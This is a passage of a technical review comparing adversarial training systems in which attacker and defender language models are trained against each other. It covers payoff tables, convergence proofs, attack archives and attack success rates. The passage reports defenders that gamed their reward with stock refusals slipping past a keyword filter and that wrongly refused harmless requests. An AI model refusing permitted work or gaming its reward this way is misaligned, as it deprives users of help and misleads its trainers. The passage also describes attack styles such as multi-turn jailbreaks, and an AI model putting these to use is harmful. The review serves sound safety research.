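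The appendix points to the first explanation. With uniform weights and $n$ members in each pool, exploitability within the table is

$$\max_i\frac{1}{n}\sum_j M_{ij}\;-\;\min_j\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_{ij},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is now a toxicity score. The first term is the best attacker's average score against the defender pool. The second is the average score of the attacker pool against the best defender. With one attacker and one defender, both terms are the same number and exploitability is zero. On this reading, the 6.2 must come from after the first iteration, when each pool had two members.

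A curve like this can fall without any further learning. Suppose the first iteration produces an attacker that scores 6.2 points higher than the original against every defender, and a defender that lowers every attacker's score by 6.2 points, and later iterations only produce copies of these two models. As the copies accumulate, the weak originals count for less in the averages. With $n$ models in each pool, the best attacker is $6.2/n$ points above its pool's average, the best defender is ahead of its pool's average by the same amount, and exploitability is $12.4/n$.

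| Iterations completed | Members in each pool | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.8 |

The example takes the starting value of 6.2 from the paper, but the final 0.8 follows from the size of the pool alone. GRTS probably did not stall like this, since Ma and colleagues' heatmap of saved attackers against saved defenders suggests that both sides improved during training. But the two published endpoints are consistent with either continued progress or 14 iterations of copying.

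Even the weights in the invented run are not as bad as they look, because putting all the weight on the improved attacker and defender would be an equilibrium of the table. The larger problem is that the curve can't reflect attacks from outside the pool.

The second explanation is that the calculation lets each side switch to a newly trained model. That would be a better test, since every iteration would include a new attempt to beat the pool. But the curve could still flatten because 20,000 dialogues are too few to find a better attack.

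A set of attackers that never joins the pool would make a more convincing test. The developer would train them separately, run them against the defenders after every iteration, and check whether the toxicity scores keep falling. Similarly, Paulus and colleagues describe the attackers that AdvGame produces as reusable tools for stress-testing models. They recommend keeping saved attackers and their prompts in controlled settings as evaluation resources. If those attackers also went back into the training pool, they would no longer provide an independent test.

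### The convergence proof

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that GRTS converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. It relies on known results about generalised weakened fictitious play, a version of fictitious play that allows imperfect best responses as long as the errors eventually vanish. With a slip in the subscripts corrected, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\pi_t+\alpha_{t+1}\big(\mathrm{BR}_{\tau_t}+Y_{t+1}\big).$$

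Here $\pi_t$ is one side's mixture after $t$ iterations, $\mathrm{BR}_{\tau_t}$ is its new best response including the diversity bonus, $\alpha_{t+1}$ is the step size and $Y_{t+1}$ is random error.

If the step size is $1/(t+1)$, the mixture is the plain average of all the responses so far, which is the same as sampling uniformly from the pool. Nash weights don't follow this rule, since they can drop an old member completely. So the proof fits a loop with uniform weights much better than one that solves for Nash weights.

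The other assumptions don't match the experiments well either. The weight on diversity, $\tau$, has to shrink to zero, but the 2023 version calls it "a tunable constant". If it does stay constant, each new attacker still trades some toxicity for novelty, and the mixture may settle away from the equilibrium.

The errors in the best responses also have to shrink to zero. In the revision's settings, each training run has the same budget and a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing makes the fifteenth response more exact than the first.

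The condition on the step sizes is too weak as well. The proposition requires only that they shrink faster than $1/\log t$. Step sizes of $1/t^2$ satisfy this, but they shrink so fast that the first model would keep half the weight forever:

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big)=\frac12 .$$

If the first model were a poor attacker, the mixture would never recover. An easy fix is to require the step sizes to sum to infinity, which $1/t$ already satisfies. The vanishing errors are a more serious obstacle.

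### Comparison with a fixed opponent

The revision has two baselines, each trained against a single fixed opponent. One is an attacker trained against the original StableLM defender, and the other is a defender trained against the original attacker. Both use the same starting models, PPO settings and number of dialogues as a single GRTS training run.

Because GRTS restarts every model, its final attacker has had no more training of its own than the baseline attacker. If the GRTS attacker does better, the likely reason is that it had better opponents. The full loop does use much more training in total, since it has to produce those opponents first.

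In the hybrid comparison, trained attackers and defenders played each other in three-round dialogues. The four toxicity scores were −9.65, +7.43, +10.02 and −6.90, so two match-ups scored well into the harmless range and two well into the harmful range. Ma and colleagues interpret this to mean that some models do well against the fixed opponent they trained with but are "immediately defeated by others". These scores are reasonable evidence that a model trained against one fixed opponent can overfit to it.

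The gain from GRTS is not evidence for Nash weights, because its models also face several opponents instead of one, and those opponents have themselves had safety or attack training. Training against only the newest opponent, or sampling uniformly from the pool, might produce the same gain. To separate these possibilities, a developer would need to run the loop with the newest opponent, with uniform weights and with Nash weights, using the same restarts and the same number of dialogues each time. The solver's contribution would be the difference between the results with uniform weights and those with Nash weights.

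Ma and colleagues also tested the attackers on open-source chat models outside the game. The results were mixed, and on some models the attacker from the fifth iteration did no better than the baseline attacker. That weakens the case that GRTS finds general weaknesses. All the defenders in its pool descend from one StableLM model, so an attacker can get better at beating them by exploiting faults that other models don't share.

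The transfer test is harder to interpret because its sampling settings differed from those used in training. The attackers wrote at a temperature of 3 instead of 1, and their messages could be up to 100 tokens long, twice the training limit. A word that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only 4.6 times as likely at 3. This added randomness may have blurred real differences between the two attackers, or it may have helped the one whose attacks depended less on exact wording. Repeating the test at a temperature of 1 would show whether the fifth-iteration attacker had really failed to improve.

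### One judge for training and testing

In the revision, a toxicity model trained on the same safety data scores both the training dialogues and the safety tests. If the attackers learned to exploit its mistakes, the tests would count those exploits as successes. The 2023 version was better in this respect because it trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge and evaluated with a separate, larger judge built on Beaver-7B. The two judges were not fully independent, though, since both came from closely related safety work.

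Ma and colleagues give an example of how this judge can go wrong. An attacker asked three chat models for a news headline mentioning Donald Trump, and they replied with ordinary political headlines. The toxicity model scored these replies 15, 7 and 12, all well above the zero threshold for harm. Perspective API, a widely used detector of toxic comments, flagged none of them.

Two of these scores are higher than +10.02, the most harmful result in the hybrid comparison, so a score of +10 from this judge doesn't establish that a response was dangerous. However, three examples chosen to illustrate a disagreement don't give an error rate, and the dialogues in the hybrid comparison may have been much worse than these headlines. Human labels for a sample of the dialogues would help clarify what the scores mean.

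The quality of the judge also affected training. Ma and colleagues ran GRTS with two toxicity models, one trained on 30,000 examples and the other on 300,000. The judge trained on the smaller dataset overfitted and gave rewards on a much larger scale. With this judge, training was less stable and the models collapsed much more severely onto a narrow range of behaviour. Nash weights could make this worse by favouring an attack with inflated scores, as with the invented style D.

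The defenders learned to get high rewards more easily by opening with a stock phrase about being an AI model and then refusing. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals with a list of key phrases, but the defenders learned many refusals that the list didn't catch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that defending is often easier than attacking, and use the pool and the diversity bonus partly to keep the two sides balanced. They don't reward variety in the defenders' responses, because refusing is such a strong strategy.

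In one sample dialogue, the attacker mentions wanting to write a book about education, and the trained defender unhelpfully replies that it can't write books. The last two prompts contain no harmful request, so the defender's harmless replies are weak evidence of a successful defence. Ma and colleagues measured helpfulness separately, on ordinary instructions. In the 2023 version, safety training made the defender less helpful, although training on three-round dialogues reduced the loss. In the revision, they recommend adding a training term that rewards the defender for predicting ordinary text, to preserve its general ability.

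Changing the payoff is a more direct remedy. The GRTS payoff grows as a response becomes less toxic, so a bland refusal can earn at least as much as a useful safe answer. In the game that Liu and colleagues define, an unsafe response earns −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and the defender also has to maintain the quality of the conversation. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so the game remains zero-sum. A defender can avoid the −1 by refusing everything, but it can earn more by answering well. Using this payoff in GRTS would require a judge that measures quality as well as toxicity.

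## Systems that weight past attackers and attack styles without solving a game

GRTS builds a payoff table, though its training may have used uniform weights. Most later systems that train an attacker and a defender together don't build one. They still weight attackers implicitly through the mix of the defender's training prompts, some of which come from the newest attacker and the rest from older attackers or stored attacks.

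### Training against the newest attacker

Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' self-play system, gives all the weight to the newest attacker. A single model plays both attacker and defender, and each batch of results updates it directly, so earlier attackers are never reused. The two roles push the shared parameters in opposite directions, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise rewards separately for each role.

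They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. They tested the models on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, while compliance with the lookalikes fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%.

These figures come from a version that also trains on 30,000 answers written by the original model. Without those answers, the ASR dropped further, to 27.2%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, also fell from 38.1% to 21.0%.

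A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, with the same kind of extra answers, had an ASR of 50.5% on WildJailbreak, so the changing attacker clearly helped there. On DAN, an older collection of jailbreak prompts, the two defenders had nearly equal ASRs of 10.4% and 10.6%. Neither method keeps a pool of attackers, so the comparison can't show whether old attackers would have helped further.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender in *MAGIC* as separate models because they expect opposing goals to cause conflicting updates in a single model. The attacker first learns from an "Attack Pool Benchmark", which contains examples of 20 ways to reword a request, with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each. The benchmark is not a pool of attackers, and MAGIC uses it only before the game starts. In the game, the defender trains for a block of steps against a frozen attacker,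 then the attacker trains against a frozen defender, with each facing only the other's current version.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on WildGuardTest, another set of harmful prompts, fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Compliance on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, was 94.5%, about the same as before training. The 14-billion-parameter model's compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

The ablations show what the moving attacker contributed to the smaller model:

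| Attacker during training | ASR, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak lookalikes | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after its initial fine-tuning | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary chat model, no attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the three, but its defender refuses fewer harmless requests. Wen and colleagues present this as a better balance, which seems fair, but it's weak evidence that a stronger attacker makes a defender harder to break.

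AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, also uses separate models but updates both at every step. On Qwen2.5-7B, its main version reduced the ASR from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and from 31.6% to 4.7% on HarmBench, while compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 100% to 94.4%. PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's responses, succeeded 7.2% of the time against the trained model, compared with 45.0% against the original.

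On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but compliance with harmless prompts that resemble attacks also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, but this 29-point drop is not, although compliance on XSTest rose by almost four points.

They also trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam from the public code, and it complied with only 72.8% of the lookalikes, compared with the 93.6% Liu and colleagues had reported. The two papers used different judges, but their scores for the untrained Llama model are within half a point of each other, so the gap probably reflects the training run more than the judge. Their harm scores differ much more. The original Qwen2.5-7B has a WildJailbreak ASR of 86.4% in one paper and 69.6% in the other, so ASRs from different papers shouldn't go into one ranking.

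Training the attacker lowered the defender's ASR in AdvGame, unlike in MAGIC. ASR on WildJailbreak was 16.6% with an attacker that learned only to follow the required format, compared with 8.5% with the trained attacker. On HarmBench the difference was small, 5.1% compared with 4.7%.

### What the safety theorems assume

All three papers offer a theoretical argument about equilibrium, but latest-only training doesn't ensure that the models reach it. Liu and colleagues argue that fixing either side prevents the adaptation needed to reach equilibrium. That is a reasonable objection to a frozen attacker, but it doesn't show that two adapting players will converge. In the invented table of three attack styles, both sides keep adapting and the defender alternates between a and b forever.

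MAGIC's theorem uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never writes. The proof again relies on the defender's option to refuse and earn at least zero. A best response therefore never includes an answer with a negative reward, which the theorem defines as unsafe. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers the average reward on each prompt, so it would allow an occasional unsafe answer if good answers made up for it.

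The stronger conclusion depends on the stronger assumption that the defender already gives the best response to every prompt, which would leave no safety problem to solve. MAGIC's training improves responses only to the prompts its current attacker writes, and nothing in the procedure keeps the defender's responses to earlier prompts from getting worse.

AdvGame's equilibrium argument treats each model as a table with a separate entry for every input, so changing the response to one prompt doesn't affect the others, and the defender can't forget how to block an old attack. The argument therefore doesn't rule out forgetting in a neural network, where all prompts share the same parameters and learning to block a new attack can undo the defence against an old one.

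### AdvGame's moving average

AdvGame does keep a trace of the past. The attacks and responses in its training data come from smoothed copies of the two models, whose parameters are running averages of earlier versions. If $\theta_t$ is the current model and $\bar\theta_t$ the smoothed copy, the update is

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_t .$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. Taken literally, the formula gives the current model 95% of the weight, so the smoothed copy would hardly differ from the current model. Under the usual meaning of a decay rate, the current model would get 5% and half the weight would belong to versions more than about 13 steps old. The second reading fits the results better, because removing the smoothing raised the WildJailbreak ASR from 8.5% to 49.5%.

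That is the largest effect in AdvGame's ablations, but it isn't evidence for keeping a pool of old attackers. Averaging two models' parameters produces a third model that may attack like neither of them, whereas a pool would expose the defender to each old attacker unchanged. The ablation also removes the smoothing from both sides at once, and Paulus and colleagues think the smoothing helps mainly by keeping the updates stable.

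### Keeping old attackers or old attacks

Saving complete attackers is the closest alternative to the PSRO loop. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 system that uses population-based training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. The attackers in a population can be weighted in any way. Under uniform sampling, a defender facing 20 saved attackers meets each one 5% of the time. If the newest attacker gets half the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, the defender adapts faster but meets each older attacker only 2.6% of the time.

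Yu and colleagues describe a related system that weights personas instead of saved models. The attacker develops new personas from old ones, and when a persona succeeds, its ancestors also get credit, with less going to each earlier generation. A bonus for rarely tried personas keeps the attacker from settling on a few favourites too soon.

Other systems store the attacks themselves and replay them. Safety self-play (SSP), by Wang and colleagues, uses a judge that scores responses from 1 to 5. According to Yu and colleagues, SSP ranks each stored attack by its latest judge score plus a bonus based on how often it has been replayed. They object that a single lucky refusal can push a dangerous attack down the ranking, and that an attack tried once can get the same score as one tried ten times. This account of SSP comes from researchers with a rival system, but the objection applies to any ranking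 based on a single noisy result.

### How DACE rewards coverage

DACE, Yu and colleagues' own system, builds on MAGIC's two-model game and adds an archive of up to 4,000 successful attacks. Each attack belongs to one of 120 cells, and each cell combines a risk category, such as privacy or elections, with a style, such as role play or misspelling. The system uses 12 of the 14 categories in a taxonomy by Meta. Yu and colleagues dropped one of the other two, sexual content, because their judge mislabelled harmless prompts in it so often that its cells would have held mostly noise.

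The attacker names its cell with each attack, and earns a bonus if the attack would make the archive more evenly spread. Let $H$ be the entropy of the archive's spread over the cells. An attack in cell $b$ raises it by

$$\Delta_b=H(\text{archive with one more attack in } b)-H(\text{archive}) .$$

With thousands of attacks in the archive, one more makes almost no difference, so the raw gain would soon be too small to guide training. DACE therefore divides it by the best gain available in any cell and sets negative values to zero:

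$$R_{\text{div}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\Delta_b}{\max_{b'}\Delta_{b'}}\right).$$

Suppose there were only three cells, holding 6, 3 and 1 attacks. One more attack in the smallest cell would raise the entropy by 0.097, the largest possible gain, so its bonus is 1. One more in the middle cell would raise the entropy by 0.019, so its bonus is 0.19. One more in the largest cell would lower the entropy, so its bonus is zero.

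A successful attack gets the full bonus and a failed one gets half. Only successes enter the archive, so a cell where the defender never fails stays empty, and failed attempts there keep receiving half the maximum bonus. This may usefully encourage the attacker to keep trying, but it could also reward the attacker for merely naming an empty cell, because the reward for correct format checks only that the cell exists. Yu and colleagues rely on the initial fine-tuning to teach the attacker to label attacks accurately, and they audited the labels afterwards.

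The bonus pushes the archive towards equal numbers in all 120 cells, so DACE in effect moves towards uniform weights over styles and categories, whatever their success rates.

### How DACE chooses attacks to replay

The defender trains on 64 new attacks and 32 replayed ones at each step, so the newest attacker gets two thirds of the weight. To choose the other third, DACE estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is. It keeps a count $s$ of replays that drew an unsafe response and a count $f$ of replays that didn't, and treats the attack's unknown success probability as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate:

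$$p\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+f),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the mean estimate. A new attack enters with $s=1$ and $f=0$, so its estimate is 2/3. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are less informative about a defender that has changed since. The table shows an example in which the defender resists one attack twice.

| Event | $s$ | $f$ | Estimate |
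|---|---|---|---|
| Attack enters the archive | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| New round | 0.9 | 0 | 66% |
| Replay, no unsafe response | 0.9 | 1 | 49% |
| New round | 0.81 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Replay, no unsafe response | 0.81 | 1.9 | 38% |

DACE deletes an attack when its estimate is below 45% and its counts add up to more than 2. This attack survives the first failed replay and is deleted after the second. Yu and colleagues say deletion takes at least three failures, but their rule requires only two.

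Each replay draws four responses and counts as a success if any of them is unsafe, so the estimate is higher than the ordinary ASR. An attack that works 16% of the time will succeed in about half of its replays. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 43% chance of drawing eight safe responses in its first two replays and then disappearing.

DACE picks the 32 attacks by Thompson sampling, drawing one random value from each attack's Beta distribution and taking the attacks with the highest draws. This is meant to replay attacks known to be dangerous while sometimes rechecking uncertain ones. When the archive holds thousands of attacks, only draws close to 1 make the top 32, and an attack with even a few failures very rarely gets one.

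| Counts | Mean estimate | Chance of a draw above 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 successes, 0 failures | 88% | 19% |
| 0.9 successes, 0 failures | 66% | 5.6% |
| 6 successes, 2 failures | 70% | 0.2% |

The attack in the last row has a higher estimate than the almost untested one above it, but is far less likely to reach 0.97. With a large archive, the system would therefore replay mostly attacks that have never failed and new ones it has barely tested.

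Those may not be the most useful attacks to train on. DACE computes the defender's learning signal by comparing the four responses to the same prompt, so that a response isn't scored lower just because its prompt is hard. But if all four responses earn the same reward, the defender learns nothing from them. An attack that succeeds half the time gives a mixture of safe and unsafe responses in 88% of replays, while one that succeeds 90% of the time does so in only 34%. Weighting by $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the attack's success rate, would favour attacks that succeed about half the time.

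A more serious drawback of deletion is that a deleted attack may become effective again. Suppose the archive holds examples of style A from the invented table. Defender a blocks them all, so DACE deletes them. If training then moves the defender to b, style A works 60% of the time again, but the archive has no examples of it left to replay. The coverage bonus partly makes up for this, because deleting attacks empties their cell and raises the reward for refilling it. DACE therefore depends on its attacker to rediscover deleted attacks.

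### DACE's results

Yu and colleagues took their baseline figures from the MAGIC paper and ran only DACE themselves for the main comparison. They also retrained MAGIC as a check. Its results differed from the published ones by 0.34 points on average and 0.75 at most, so the borrowed figures seem safe to use. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main results are:

| System | ASR, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak lookalikes | Compliance, XSTest |
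|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 99.4% | 94.0% |

This is a large improvement with no visible increase in wrongful refusals. The gain over MAGIC was much smaller on the other two models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the WildJailbreak ASR was 7.5% for DACE and 7.6% for MAGIC. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.8% for DACE and 14.7% for MAGIC, but DACE complied with fewer harmless XSTest requests (89.4% against 93.2%). The judge that scored these tests also supplied the training rewards, though Yu and colleagues report that DACE kept its lead under two other judges.

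A separate test on HarmBench used GPT-4o as the judge and covered six conditions, five of which were automated attacks that DACE had not trained on. DACE had the lowest ASR in all six conditions on all three models. Its ASR was on average 4.3 points lower than MAGIC's on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 points lower on Qwen2.5-14B and 11.3 points lower on Llama. These results come from single training runs, so some of the variation between models may be chance.

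Attacks spread over several messages remained very effective. X-Teaming, which uses such attacks and gets ten tries at each harmful request, succeeded on 79.1% of requests against DACE's Qwen2.5-7B defender, 85.4% against MAGIC's, and 94.9% against the original model. DACE's grid describes single messages, so neither its coverage bonus nor its archive prepares the defender for an attack that builds up over a conversation.

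The ablations suggest that the coverage bonus broadens the range of attacks, while replaying attacks from the archive helps the defender keep resisting old ones. Without the bonus, attacks reached only 34.7% of the grid, but the defender resisted old attacks almost as well as with it. Without replay, attacks reached 99.1% of the grid, but old attacks regained much of their effectiveness. These tests support keeping an archive, but they don't show that Thompson sampling picks better attacks from it than a random draw would.

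Coverage also overstates how much more varied DACE's attacker became, because a cell counts as covered after a single attack. Late in training, DACE's attacker covered 88% of the cells and MAGIC's covered 46%. Their entropies, which account for how often each cell is used, were close, at 3.46 and 3.38. These are equivalent to using about 32 and 29 cells equally often. The final archive is far more even, equivalent to 74 cells. So the defender's extra variety seems to come more from the archive than from what the attacker was writing late in training.

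The extra computation is modest. The archive is stored in ordinary memory, and the 32 replayed prompts raise the number of responses to generate by about 25% per round. Co-training itself adds more computation than that. Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, before adding the conversation examples.

### Weighting styles by the worst case

DACE aims for equal coverage of all styles, although some are harder to defend against than others. Minimax weighting gives more training to the styles that currently do the most damage. It needs only one defender, with parameters $\theta$, and the defender's ASR $r_i(\theta)$ on each style. Training looks for

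$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_i p_i\,r_i(\theta).$$

For a fixed defender, the maximum puts all the weight on the most successful style, so training minimises the defender's worst ASR instead of its average. Moving all the weight from one style to another would make training erratic. The multiplicative-weights rule shifts the weight more gradually, and here it uses the success rates $r_i(\theta)$ against the defender in training instead of those against a saved pool.

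Group distributionally robust optimisation uses this kind of rule for groups of training data, so that a model can't get a good average by doing badly on a small group. For image classifiers, the groups can be types of attack, such as different ways of slightly altering an image's pixels. For a language model, they could be the ten styles in DACE's grid.

In the invented example, the weights start equal, the step size is 5, and training moves the defender from a to b.

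| Current defender | ASR of A, B, C | New weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0%, 40%, 30% | 8%, 57%, 35% |
| b | 60%, 0%, 30% | 42%, 16%, 42% |

Sampling in proportion to the current success rates would drop style B completely after the second step. Minimax weighting keeps B at 16% because the weights depend on all the success rates so far. It also gives C as much weight as A, because C has done equally well over the two steps, though it was never the best in either.

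If the defender could only be a, b or c, and always switched to whichever did best against the current weights, the average weights would approach the Nash solution for small enough steps. The developer would have solved the game without filling in a payoff table. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because a few updates to a neural network don't produce a best response.

The success rates can come from ordinary training prompts, but they are noisy. With 96 prompts in a batch and ten styles, each style gets about ten prompts. If a style's true success rate is 30%, the typical error is about 15 points. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but slows the reaction to forgetting.

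Like the Nash solver, minimax weighting can put too much weight on styles with false successes, such as the invented style D, whose measured ASR is 30%. Once the other styles' ASRs fall below 30%, D's weight keeps growing until D takes up nearly all the training. One remedy is to subtract from each style's ASR the lowest ASR that a defender trained only on that style can reach. For D this would be 30%, leaving an excess of zero. But this remedy requires a separate training run for each style, and the lowest ASR in one run may not be the lowest possible.

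A developer can discourage blanket refusals by adding a group of harmless requests and using its refusal rate in place of the ASR. The rule compares the two rates directly, so the developer has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one unsafe response.

### Policies, prompts and styles as pool members

Saving an attacker preserves something different from storing prompts or naming styles. A saved attacker can write new attacks for requests it has never seen, so the defender can't beat it by memorising its wording. However, the developer has to store and run the model, and may not know how it differs from the other saved attackers. A saved attacker also keeps its limitations, so one that had collapsed onto a single framing when the developer saved it will keep using that framing.

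The developer can read stored prompts and replay them exactly with little compute. But the defender may learn to refuse a particular wording while remaining vulnerable to the same trick in other words. DACE would then drop the stored prompt after it failed on replay, even though the strategy behind it still works. With a saved attacker or a style label, the developer could test new wordings.

Styles are the easiest to understand and the least sensitive to wording, but they depend on someone listing the right ones. Wen and colleagues report that their attacker learned to combine role play with translation into another language, a combination absent from its training examples. DACE's grid includes role play but not translation and allows only one style per attack, so it would give the combination the same label as plain role play. Both would then get the same weight, even if the defender blocked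 one and not the other.

The choice also determines whether a payoff table is practical to measure. By the Hoeffding bound, measuring one defender's ASR to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 dialogues for ten styles, 5,200 for 16 saved attackers, 51,000 for all 120 cells of DACE's grid and 2.4 million for 4,000 stored prompts. A developer who stores prompts practically has to use a rough running estimate like DACE's, while one who keeps a few attackers or styles can measure the table and inspect it.

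## What measured attacker-against-defender tables show

How much a solver can help depends on the payoff table. If the newest attacker has the highest ASR against every defender, the Nash equilibrium gives it all the weight, just as latest-only training does without a table. If different attackers do best against different defenders, as in the invented table of three styles, a mixture may do better than any single attacker. In the tables from the Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) and DACE, later attackers mostly look stronger than earlier ones. Results for MAGIC's attacker show that the newest one can be the weakest.

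### Checking a table for cycles

Attackers never play each other, so a cycle must involve both attackers and defenders. For example, attacker X does best against defender x, defender y resists X better than x does, attacker Y does best against y, and x resists Y better than y does. Attackers can rank differently against different defenders without producing a cycle. If one defender has the lowest attack success rate against every attacker, the defending side has no reason to switch, and the attacking side plays whatever works best against that defender.

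The easiest check is for dominance, where one attacker has the highest ASR in every column. A less demanding check looks for a saddle point, a cell that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. A table has one exactly when

$$\max_i\min_j M_{ij}=\min_j\max_i M_{ij}.$$

The left side is the ASR that the best single attacker can guarantee, and the right side is the worst-case ASR of the best single defender. At a saddle point, one attacker and one defender form an equilibrium, and neither needs to mix. In the invented table, the left side is 0% and the right side is 40%.

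A developer can also solve the table and count the attackers with positive weight, but noise inflates this count. Suppose ten attackers were equally good, and so were ten defenders. With independent measurement errors, only about one table in 9,200 would have a saddle point, ignoring ties, so the solver would almost always return a mixture even though any other weights would do just as well. The gain from mixing is more informative than the count. In the invented table, the mixture guarantees the attacking side 26.7%, compared with 0% for any single style, and that difference is far too large to be measurement error.

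Balduzzi and colleagues split tables of agents that play each other into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For attackers and defenders, the same calculation amounts to removing the row and column averages:

$$M_{ij}=\mu+a_i+d_j+c_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $a_i$ is how far attacker $i$'s average lies above it, $d_j$ is the same for defender $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is what remains. If every $c_{ij}$ is zero, the attackers rank in the same order against every defender, and the one with the largest $a_i$ dominates. In the invented table, the $c_{ij}$ terms account for 83% of the variation between cells, measured by squared differences from $\mu$.

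A nonzero remainder $c_{ij}$ doesn't prove that there is a cycle. ASR can't fall below zero, so attackers' ASRs have less room to differ against a strong defender than against a weak one, and this alone makes some $c_{ij}$ differ from zero. The split is therefore most useful for ruling cycles out, and the saddle-point check is a better way to test whether the weights need to mix.

### The GRTS heatmaps

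Ma and colleagues played attackers from different iterations against defenders from different iterations and drew a heatmap of ASR for each of the three dialogue rounds. In the first round, ASR falls from 52% to 1% as the defender improves. The prompts in that round come from a dataset, so the choice of attacker makes no difference and the heatmap can't show a cycle. For the later rounds, the figures in the text give the corners of the table:

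| | Untrained defender | Last defender |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 40% | near 0% |
| Last attacker | 70% | about 10% |

The last attacker and the last defender are each stronger than their earlier versions against both opponents, so a solver would put all the weight on that pair. If the top-right cell is 0%, the ranking part accounts for 97% of the variation. Between the corners, Ma and colleagues describe ASR as rising with the attacker's iteration and falling with the defender's, but that general trend could still include small reversals between neighbouring iterations.

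The paper also plots the average of the three rounds as a surface, which can make the defenders look more ordered than they are. The 51-point fall in the first round adds 17 points to the last defender's average lead over the untrained one, whichever attacker they face. If the last defender were weaker against some attacker in the later rounds, the average might hide it. The separate heatmaps avoid this problem and also show that the gaps grow during a dialogue, because a high ASR in one round tends to rise in the next and a low one tends to fall.

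Ma and colleagues tested two of the saved attackers, from iterations 5 and 12, on eight open models from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives their attack success rate (ASR) in the third round, along with results for the attacker before reinforcement learning and for the baseline trained against a fixed defender.

| Target model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed-defender baseline | Iteration 5 | Iteration 12 |
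|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31% | 24% | 23% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral | 21% | 26% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The attacker from iteration 12 does best against every model, so a solver would give it all the weight. The other three rank differently from model to model, but differences in rank among dominated attackers don't affect a solver's weights.

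The first round gives a rough check on noise because its prompts come from the same dataset whichever attacker follows. The first-round ASR on Zephyr ranges from 39% to 46% across the four tests, so differences of a few points between the weaker attackers mean little. In the third round, the attacker from iteration 12 leads the next best by 7 to 25 points. Its smallest leads are on the Llama models, where the first-round results vary by only two or three points.

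This table includes only two members of the GRTS pool, and Ma and colleagues chose them to show how well the most aggressive attackers could do. The exploitability curve runs to iteration 15, so the table can't show whether the last three attackers were even stronger or had started to decline.

### Payoff variance and the spinning top

Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that their game contains strong cycles. They rely on the spinning-top hypothesis from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020), which arranges a game's strategies in the shape of an upright spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The middle is wide because there are many moderately good ways to play, and each has its counter. Among the strongest strategies, around the Nash equilibrium, the cycles shrink.

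If red teaming has this shape, a defender trained only against the newest attacker could cycle among strategies of middling strength without improving. Training against a large and varied pool should make the defender stronger, because it would have to resist many styles of attack at once. The pool would matter most in the middle of training and less near the end.

As evidence, Ma and colleagues report that the variance of the payoffs rises and then falls during training. They also plot the standard deviation, which adds no information because it is the square root of the variance. Variance measures how much payoffs differ, and they can differ a lot even in a perfectly ranked game.

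Suppose each new attacker and each new defender is one point stronger than the last for four iterations, and then both sides stop improving. The payoff is the attacker's strength minus the defender's, so there are no cycles at all. As the pools grow, the variance of the table changes as follows:

| Members in each pool | Variance of the payoffs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
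| 10 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 |

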